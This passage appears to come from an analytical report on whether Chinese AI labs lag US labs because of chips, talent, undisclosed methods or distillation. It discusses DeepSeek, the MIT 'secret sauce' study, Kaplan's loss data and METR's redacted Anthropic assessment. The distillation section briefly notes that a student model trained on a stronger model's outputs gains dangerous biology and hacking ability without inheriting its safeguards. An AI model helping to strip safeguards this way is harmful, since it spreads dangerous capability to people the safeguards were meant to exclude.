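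Liang added that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train such a model even with all 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from its funding round. At the 2025 price of smuggled B200 servers in China, 50,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, so he was probably counting more than the chips for one run. DeepSeek would also need a data centre and months of experiments. He said it couldn't afford to use so large a model after training it, either.

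### What Liang had to gain

A founder raising money has good reason to blame a lack of computing power, because investors can help pay for more. Their money would do less to fix a shortage of ideas or capable people. The claim that DeepSeek gets comparable results from a twentieth of the compute also makes the company look like a bargain.

But Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round, more than any other investor, so he probably believed much of what he told the others. Admitting to a lag of 12 to 18 months also wasn't an obvious way to win them over, since most outside estimates are shorter.

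### What others in the field say

In January 2026, Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that the United States may have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his team used the vast majority of its compute to deliver what customers needed.

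The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called that very optimistic. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, gives "less than 20%" and specifies that the company would have to get ahead through fundamental breakthroughs. ChinaTalk cut the discussion by about half, which may explain the difference.

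Lin wasn't raising money, but his complaint is partly about Alibaba's priorities. Alibaba is one of China's richest AI companies and chooses how to divide its chips between customers and researchers.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company had quite a good chance of leading if China could solve its lithography problems and find more business customers willing to pay. He worried more about attitudes, saying that Chinese researchers can usually reproduce something within months once others have shown that it works, but few want to spend years on a problem that may have no solution. He also pointed out that OpenAI had started on these models in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, so the Chinese labs had had less time to build a shared understanding of the work.

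Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has helped build several open models, visited most of the leading Chinese labs that spring. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he writes that a shortage of Nvidia chips limited progress at all of them. He thinks the labs are very well suited to following quickly, partly because their researchers are willing to do unglamorous work and argue less about whose ideas go into the final model. Many of the main contributors are still students, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships.

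Visitors to the labs saw only what their hosts showed them. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group that toured the labs, warns that the people they met were trying to make a good impression. A commenter on Lambert's post, who claimed to work at one of the labs, said the labs' rivalry was stronger than Lambert had noticed.

### How a shortage of chips could weaken researchers

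Lin's remark about customers suggests how the process might start. Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips and needs 16,000 of them to serve its users, which leaves 4,000 for research. If it got another 20,000 and demand stayed the same, it would have 24,000 for research, six times as many. A chip shortage can therefore reduce the chips left for research by a much larger share than it reduces the total.

A lab with few research chips has to run fewer and smaller trials. Lin said that Qwen's 1.8-billion-parameter model began as an internal test model because the team couldn't run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter one. A lab that can't repeat a promising test on a larger model has to take a risk on the idea or drop it.

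Small improvements are especially easy to miss. 虎嗅网's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) reports that Azhar and Petrovic visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies and learned that several labs accept a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. A lab with that rule would reject five improvements of 10% each, even though together they would make a model 61% more efficient.

Researchers also learn from their experiments, including the failures. Someone who has seen a hundred large training runs go wrong will recognise problems that are new to someone who has seen five. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek lets its staff spend about half their time on their own projects, but only if compute is available. In the summary it published with the transcript, 虎嗅网 attributes DeepSeek's disadvantage in talent to having fewer opportunities to experiment.

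A lab with 20 times as much compute would do research about 4.5 times as fast, under the rough square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimate. That is a serious disadvantage for a lab like DeepSeek, but a good team could partly make up for it by learning from what others publish.

### What chips don't explain

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than compute alone would predict. Azhar and Petrovic estimated that China has an eighth of America's usable compute, which by the usual scaling trends should mean a lag of more than two years. They found a lag of only six to eight months and concluded that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as the trends predict. But some of that advantage probably comes from following others.

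Chinese labs have also developed useful methods with few chips. Chan told Congress about DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long documents and which Zhipu and others have adopted. Moonshot has developed another design that can handle up to a million tokens. At AGI-Next, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that the company had doubled what its model learned from each token by changing the optimiser, the software that adjusts the model's parameters during training.

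Most of these methods save computation, though. A lab that is short of chips has a strong reason to look for such savings and can often test them on small models. Its record is weaker evidence of whether it could discover methods that work only at a very large scale.

Liang gave investors examples that don't fit his main claim. According to The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which translates part of the discussion, he said that exploratory research needs very few chips and depends on ideas. He also said that the main gap in post-training is in high-quality data labelling, where people write or check the examples a model learns from. He said American companies had started earlier, while Chinese labs had been working seriously on it for only about half a year. He thought time was the bottleneck and that neither money nor chips would speed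 things up much, though earlier in the session he had said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to label as much data as the Americans.

Liang said about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling. Lambert heard similar accounts from other labs. Chinese training-data vendors are often not very good, so researchers spend much of their time making their own practice tasks for reinforcement learning. American labs can buy these tasks from specialist firms, and Lambert had heard of labs paying more than $10 million for a single set. Chinese labs may be short of researchers' time partly because they can't buy good data.

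There is also some tension in Liang's remarks about talent. He called the shortage of AI talent temporary and compared it with past shortages of web developers and pilots, which he said ended quickly. But if a lack of chips causes the talent gap, training more people won't close it while chips remain scarce. He may have been thinking of different groups, since China can train many competent engineers in two or three years, but only labs with enormous clusters can give them experience of the largest runs.

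### Who built DeepSeek's models

The best public data on a Chinese lab's staff come from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. It maps where each person had studied and worked over time, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution (2026) published Zegart and Johnston's update, which added the V3.2 and V4 papers.

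| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors whose careers they could trace | 201 | 271 |
| Share of those who had only been at Chinese institutions | 55% | 54% |
| Share of those who had ever been at a US institution | 24% | 30% |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, 31 core authors | about 700 | 1,200 |

Most of DeepSeek's researchers didn't need American training to build a strong model. In the first study, 63% of those with American ties had spent only one year in the United States. Thirty-one core authors are named on all seven papers, and ten of them have spent their entire careers in China.

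The exact share is uncertain because Zegart and Johnston couldn't trace 85 of the 356 authors. It would be 65% if all 85 had spent their careers in China, and 41% if none had. The untraced authors may well be young researchers with few earlier papers, which would make the higher figure more likely.

Citation counts are a weaker measure of talent. They rose partly because DeepSeek's own papers had become famous, and a few people with very high counts skew the average. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* gives the core team's average in 2025 as 1,554, more than twice the median. Still, the 80 researchers with American ties had the most citations, 4,108 on average, so DeepSeek has benefited from American institutions too.

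### Where top researchers work

DeepSeek is an unusually successful lab, so its staff may not be typical of China's AI talent. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, looked more broadly at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. About 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. Among roughly the top 2% of the field, more than half worked in the United States and about an eighth in China. These figures are old, and the share working in China had been rising fast.

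People disagree about whether Chinese researchers in America are going home. In the Hoover update, 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers is bound to include many people who returned. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

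Some senior people with experience at a leading lab have moved to China. Besides Yao, they include Wu Yonghui, who left Google in early 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's AI lab. If lack of experience were the main obstacle, such hires should help a lab catch up. Yet the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison came from Moonshot, not Tencent. The comparison excludes ByteDance's leading model, which is closed. Two recruits are also too few to settle the matter, especially as they may have needed time to build their teams.

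Pay can't fully explain why more researchers don't leave American labs for DeepSeek. Junior researchers earn far more at OpenAI or Anthropic, but DeepSeek could now match some American offers. Paying 100 people $1 million each for a year would cost less than 2% of what it raised in 2026, and Liang reportedly said that salaries were a relatively small part of AI companies' spending. Experienced researchers may prefer to stay where they have more chips, which would support Liang's argument, but they may also stay because they have families and careers in America.

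Chinese authorities have tried to keep AI talent from leaving. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports. Such limits may help Chinese labs keep staff, but they also make it harder for researchers to meet people who know the leading labs' methods.

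### Good researchers and experience of large projects

Hoover's figures show that China has plenty of good researchers, but publication records don't show how many have managed a training run on 100,000 chips. DeepSeek's core authors have worked together on several generations of models since 2024, so they are experienced by Chinese standards. But they trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and many problems appear only on much larger clusters.

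Liang seems to value that experience highly. According to the summary of the leaked text, a stable team is the one interest he won't compromise on, and Liu reports that the firmest condition of DeepSeek's financing was a ban on poaching staff. If chips were enough to produce talent, he could replace anyone who left once he had more chips.

A lab also has to learn more than how to run a huge cluster. Meituan's engineers kept 50,000 chips working together, but their model, LongCat, still fell well short of the frontier.

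Comparing labs within China is a better test of Liang's argument, because they all face the same export controls. Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money and computing power than DeepSeek, so they should be the technical leaders if compute reliably produces talent and methods. But Lambert writes on Interconnects that Chinese researchers respect DeepSeek most for its judgement about research, even though they expect Alibaba and ByteDance to win more of the market. Liang's argument could still be right given Lin's account, since a rich company that uses most of its chips to serve customers may have few left for research. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how many chips each lab's researchers can use, and none of these companies publishes that.

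## The MIT study of secret methods, and Anthropic's contrary account

Outsiders can compare a model's scores with the compute used to train it, though they can't see how many chips each lab's researchers use. If two labs train with the same compute and one gets a better model, that lab probably has better methods. Three researchers at MIT made this comparison for 809 models and concluded in February 2026 that compute explains most of the best models' advantage. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent progress had come mainly from better methods.

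### How the MIT study works

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects such as law and physics, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing would earn zero. They estimated training compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. Then they fitted this equation:

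ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, C is its training compute and β₀ is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and about 0.8 at 69%. Working in log-odds keeps the predicted scores between 0% and 100%.

| Term | What it captures |
|---|---|
| β log₁₀(C) | scale: the gain from each tenfold increase in compute |
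| δ | shared progress: how much better models got from one period to the next at the same compute, whoever made them |
| ν | the developer's "secret sauce": how much better one company's models are than others with the same compute and date |
| ε | everything else about the individual model, such as a specialty or a failed experiment |

Mertens and colleagues used three periods of nine to 12 months each, and δ compares the later two with the first. For ν, they gave each of ten companies its own effect and sorted all other developers into three groups by size, with the small developers as the baseline.

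### From coefficients to compute

The fitted value of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or 2.2. That would take a model from 50% to 69%.

The effect of the last period, δ, is 0.692. To find out how much extra compute would have had the same effect, set β log₁₀(M) equal to δ and solve for M:

M = 10^(δ/β) = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

A typical model from the last period thus scored as well as a model from the first period that used 7.5 times as much compute. Researchers multiply compute by such a factor to get *effective compute*, which puts better methods and more chips on the same scale.

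The same formula turns each developer's coefficient into an efficiency multiplier:

| Developer | Coefficient (standard error) | Efficiency compared with small developers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 times |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 times |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 times |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 times |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 times |
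| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 times |
| 01.AI, a Beijing start-up | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 times |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60.5 times |
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61 times |

The Chinese companies are scattered through this list. DeepSeek is last, but Alibaba is slightly ahead of Google and Meta, and 01.AI is ahead of OpenAI. If Chinese labs trailed because they lacked American labs' secret methods, they should be bunched near the top of the list, where efficiency is lowest.

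But the figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to settle the matter. OpenAI's 95% confidence interval runs from one-fifth to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency. The study is therefore least informative about the labs that supposedly have the best secrets. Microsoft's figure is more precise but probably overstates its efficiency. Its models in these years were mostly small ones from the Phi series, which it trained partly on text written by larger models, and the study doesn't count the compute used to produce that text.

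### What the study found

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Compute explained 32% of the differences in score among all models and 45% among models from the ten main companies. Developer effects explained 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress only 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% was specific to individual models. Even within one company, models near the top of the range turned compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

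Compute mattered most at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Over the same interval, the top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold, or by 3.7 powers of ten. At 0.789 log-odds per power of ten, that growth added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

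Methods mattered more for small models. Among the main companies, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to that drop. When small developers are included, the drop was nearly 8,000-fold.

Mertens and colleagues infer that a company or country without plenty of compute will probably fall behind the frontier, even if it can cheaply reproduce what frontier models could do a year or two earlier. If they're right, hardware is the best explanation for the Chinese labs' lag.

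### Problems with the compute figures

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai of 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27, FLOP. Such estimates matter because the equation credits to compute whatever it doesn't credit to methods. If the true figure were a tenth as large, OpenAI would have used its compute ten times as efficiently as the estimate implies. The study finds a large negative model effect for GPT-4.5, which is what one would expect if the estimate were too high.

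To address this weakness, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from that website. In that version, the best model of the last period is DeepSeek V3, with 73.2%. Its log-odds are 1.8 higher than Llama 2's, and compute accounts for 1.5 of that, so scale still seems to be the main factor.

But the study enters V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, the rule of six's result for all 671 billion of its parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion on each token, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth as much and about four times Llama 2's compute. With the same β, compute would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter, and methods of one kind or another would account for the rest. This isn't a proper re-estimate, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would change β too. Still, the check was supposed to show that scale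 dominates even without the guesses, and it doesn't.

The same error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. Correcting it would raise V3's multiplier from 2.3 to about 41. DeepSeek's average would rise by less because it covers several models, but probably by enough to move DeepSeek out of last place.

### Other weaknesses

The figure of 7.5 for shared progress is an average over very different models. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation separately to the main companies' smaller and larger models, and the results are far apart:

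| Sample | β | Last-period effect (δ) | Implied shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 times |
| Main companies, 61 smaller models | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 times |
| Main companies, 61 larger models | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 times |

Each half has only 61 models, so these estimates have wide margins of error. But if 0.467 is the right value for large models, the 5,000-fold growth in compute explains 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or about two thirds of the gap instead of all of it.

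MMLU-Pro is also a single test, and a company that trained for it would appear to have good secret methods. Results on a harder mathematics test were broadly similar, with compute accounting for 73% of the top model's performance, but shared progress rose to 11 times and the spread within companies to 186 times. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics.

The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't record how much compute a model uses for reasoning. When they are included, the frontier appears to depend less on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The study therefore leaves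 out what may have been the most important new method of the period.

Giving each developer one fixed effect causes another problem, because companies adopt methods at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. He suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit, despite having plenty of chips and experienced researchers, even though DeepSeek had reproduced o1 within months. He admits that the data are sparse, and others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI tools that help with research.

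### Methods that work only at scale

The equation treats a good method as a fixed multiplier, worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Thompson, one of its authors, also co-wrote a study that casts doubt on this, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The study started from an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the main innovations of those years from a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Together, these innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of ten, and other innovations from the literature reduced it by less than another factor of ten.

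Most of the missing gains came from two changes whose value grows with compute. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, which today's language models use. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other change corrected a formula for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, which came from a 2020 paper led by the same Jared Kaplan. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That calculation extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters.

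Mertens and colleagues checked whether β had grown over time, as it would if newer methods worked better at scale. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so they kept a single value. Their data can't rule out a rise that large, which would matter a good deal at the frontier.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how such methods make it hard to separate gains from compute and gains from technique. Suppose a lab trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to do as well. The lab would report a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. If it had tested the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, it might have found only a 2.5-fold gain, because the rest appeared only when the lab had more compute.

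### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress cuts the compute a model needs by a factor of three each year, according to the traditional estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes from a 2024 paper. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about six each year, with a very wide margin of error. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability to avoid relying on a single test.

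Two other experiments give lower figures, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public data sets and published designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years.

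| Source | Period | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 2012–2023 | at most 1.5 times |
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |
| The 2024 paper | 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | early 2023 to late 2024 | 3.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | 6 times |

The studies of small models find the lowest rates, as expected if many methods help only at scale. Patel and Han could also test only what labs had published. Their result suggests that data recipes, which companies rarely disclose, may be more valuable secrets than model design.

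These rates help translate a lag into effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models. If methods also improve threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, and a seven-month lag means a gap of about 4.3 times. If methods improve sixfold a year, the gap is about 6.5 times. A lab could be that far behind because its training runs are smaller or because its methods are worse, and its benchmark scores would look the same either way.

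### Kaplan's account

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI's proposal that labs agree to slow down at certain levels of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. He published Anthropic's losses for the first time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, lists losses of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2.

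Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to account for most of the growth in capabilities, so a model's training compute is now a poor guide to its ability. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心. If outsiders have also overestimated other closed labs' compute, the MIT study credits compute with gains that came from better methods. The study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is at least 40 times what most of the much stronger 2026 Claude models used.

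The article also shows how much a model can improve after pre-training. On OpenAI's own test text, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as the older GPT-4o, yet they scored far higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 represents the frontier in the MIT study, but o1, which the study excludes, was already better. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the improvements in o1 and o3 may still have required more of it.

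By a rough calculation, whether methods "dominate" depends on how fast they improve. In 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note quoted on Simon Willison's blog. At $2 per chip-hour and the average speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, stayed under 10^26, it used at most about five times as much compute. Over the 19 months between the two models, sixfold yearly progress in methods would be equivalent to a 17-fold increase in compute, so methods would clearly dominate. Threefold yearly progress would be equivalent to a less than sixfold increase, about the same as the extra compute.

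Anthropic's claim is hard to check because it covers only "most" models, and the largest may be exceptions. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used about 10^27 FLOP for that model. Anthropic's claim and Greenblatt's guess could both be right.

Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Evidence that powerful models need less than 10^26 helps its case. But Anthropic also wants to keep chips out of China, and a claim that compute hardly matters would undermine the argument for doing so. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement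 learning.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence that it has valuable secrets. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts how staff from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw internal data on unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

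The published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". In an earlier case, also quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic withheld the details of a research advance from the public as "research-sensitive" but shared more of them with outside reviewers.

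METR had seen the redacted material, so Anthropic's word isn't the only evidence that it was important. But the redactions don't show that Anthropic's methods are years ahead. The redacted material may not even be mainly about methods, since figures on compute or staffing could also help a rival decide where to invest. Companies also tend to keep more secret than they need to, because they gain little by publishing.

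Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger runs, better data and better designs all reduce loss, so the faster decline alone doesn't show the cause. 机器之心 adds that, according to METR, growth in OpenAI's capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much.

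### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts disagree partly because they cover different periods. The MIT data stop in March 2025, and Kaplan is mainly describing what came afterwards. The accounts also differ in what they count as compute. Mertens and colleagues include only the compute used to train the finished model, but Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took just 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending. Whatever OpenAI learned from the other 90% appears in the MIT equation as a developer effect, or as shared progress once other labs have picked it up. A lab without enough compute for experiments would therefore appear to lack good methods.

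Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula, borrowed from Greenblatt, for this relationship:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose two labs have equally good researchers, but one has 20 times the experiment compute, the advantage Liang Wenfeng attributed to the leading American labs. It makes progress 20^0.45, or 3.9, times as fast. If its methods improve sixfold in a year, the other lab's improve only 1.6-fold. The first lab then gets almost four times as much out of each unit of training compute, entirely because it could run more experiments. Publishing all its methods would close that gap, but if it kept them secret, the gap would grow each year. Hardware and undisclosed methods would then be parts of the same explanation, because the lab would need its extra chips to find better methods and secrecy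 to keep other labs from using them.

Tadepalli applies the formula to METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute to test their ideas, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

The exponent of 0.45 is an assumption, though, and economists haven't managed to measure how far good researchers can make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The result depends on how large experiments have to be. If experiments must grow along with frontier models, extra researchers can barely substitute for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes that labs randomly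 vary how much staff and compute each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of either.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computation was used to develop the innovations in leading open models. Some required a lot of computation because researchers had to train large models to develop them, but not all did. A lab short of chips can therefore still invent some methods, as DeepSeek has.

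If running more experiments does lead to better methods, new chips would help a Chinese lab only gradually. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling its experiment compute would speed up its research by 37%, and the lab would then have to use the better methods in a new model. For the first several months, the chips would appear to have made no difference.

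## Copying from stronger models

A lab that can't run many experiments can learn from labs that have already run them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese labs of copying American models on an enormous scale by training their own models on the answers. Copying might explain both how labs with so few chips stay within months of the frontier and why they haven't passed it.

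### How methods spread between labs

Labs publish some of their methods in papers. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, Schneider and Hauser (2024) asked podcast hosts Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli how the rest leaks out. Wang said it was mostly through parties in San Francisco. Researchers who studied or worked together talk to one another, and California lets them leave for a rival with whatever they have learned, though not with the company's intellectual property.

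This kind of talk helps nearby labs most. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the announcement, though it had a working method somewhat earlier.

Staff who change jobs bring practical experience as well as ideas. Some of the team at Mistral, a French lab, had worked on Meta's Llama, and Mistral soon made a better model for its size. Tencent and ByteDance have also hired senior people from OpenAI and Google. But Fanelli warned that someone with a good idea also needs colleagues who can make it run on a large cluster. Suppliers can pass on knowledge too. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical help with R1, according to records obtained by a congressional committee.

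Open weights give a lab a finished model, which saves it the cost of training one. In 2024 the best open-weight models came from Meta and Mistral. The best are now Chinese, so Chinese labs probably gain more from one another's weights than from American ones.

Theft is the hardest channel to assess. Wang and Fanelli thought that stolen GPT-4 weights would have been worth less than people assumed, because the thief would also have needed matching code and many chips, and the model was already two years old. Someone who stole a new model today could match the frontier immediately, but would still have to work out how to build the next one.

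### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *v* a probability of p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the training software adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives "big" 60%, "large" 30% and "huge" 10%. The student learns all three figures from a single example.

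A rival lab usually sees only the text the teacher wrote, such as the word "big". The sum then becomes −ln q("big"), the same quantity a lab minimizes in ordinary pre-training. Training on another company's answers is therefore a looser form of distillation that needs more examples but no access to the teacher's parameters.

The teacher can also write practice problems for reinforcement learning, grade the student's attempts, or clean up data. Zhipu used Claude for all three, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

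### What the student learns

DeepSeek tested distillation openly by training several of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, that is only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
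| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student did much better on competition mathematics than DeepSeek's V3, which scored 39%, but about ten points worse on science questions. Competition problems mostly require long, careful reasoning, which the examples demonstrate. Science questions also require knowledge, and a small model has less room to store it.

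A model trained on another model's outputs also picks up its style. Some researchers look for unusual words that a model favours to guess which model it was trained on. Epoch AI says this evidence could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but it is unsure how much weight to give the evidence.

Anthropic reports that in its own experiments the gains spread beyond the subjects in the examples, including to dangerous biology and hacking. It also says that the stronger model's safeguards don't carry over.

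A stronger model's answers don't reveal which data its developer trained it on, which experiments failed, or how engineers kept a huge cluster running. But a model that can write code can also help another lab with its own training work. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and to research model designs, so Claude may have given Alibaba help that it couldn't have gotten just by training a model on Claude's answers.

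### The accusations

In a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out.

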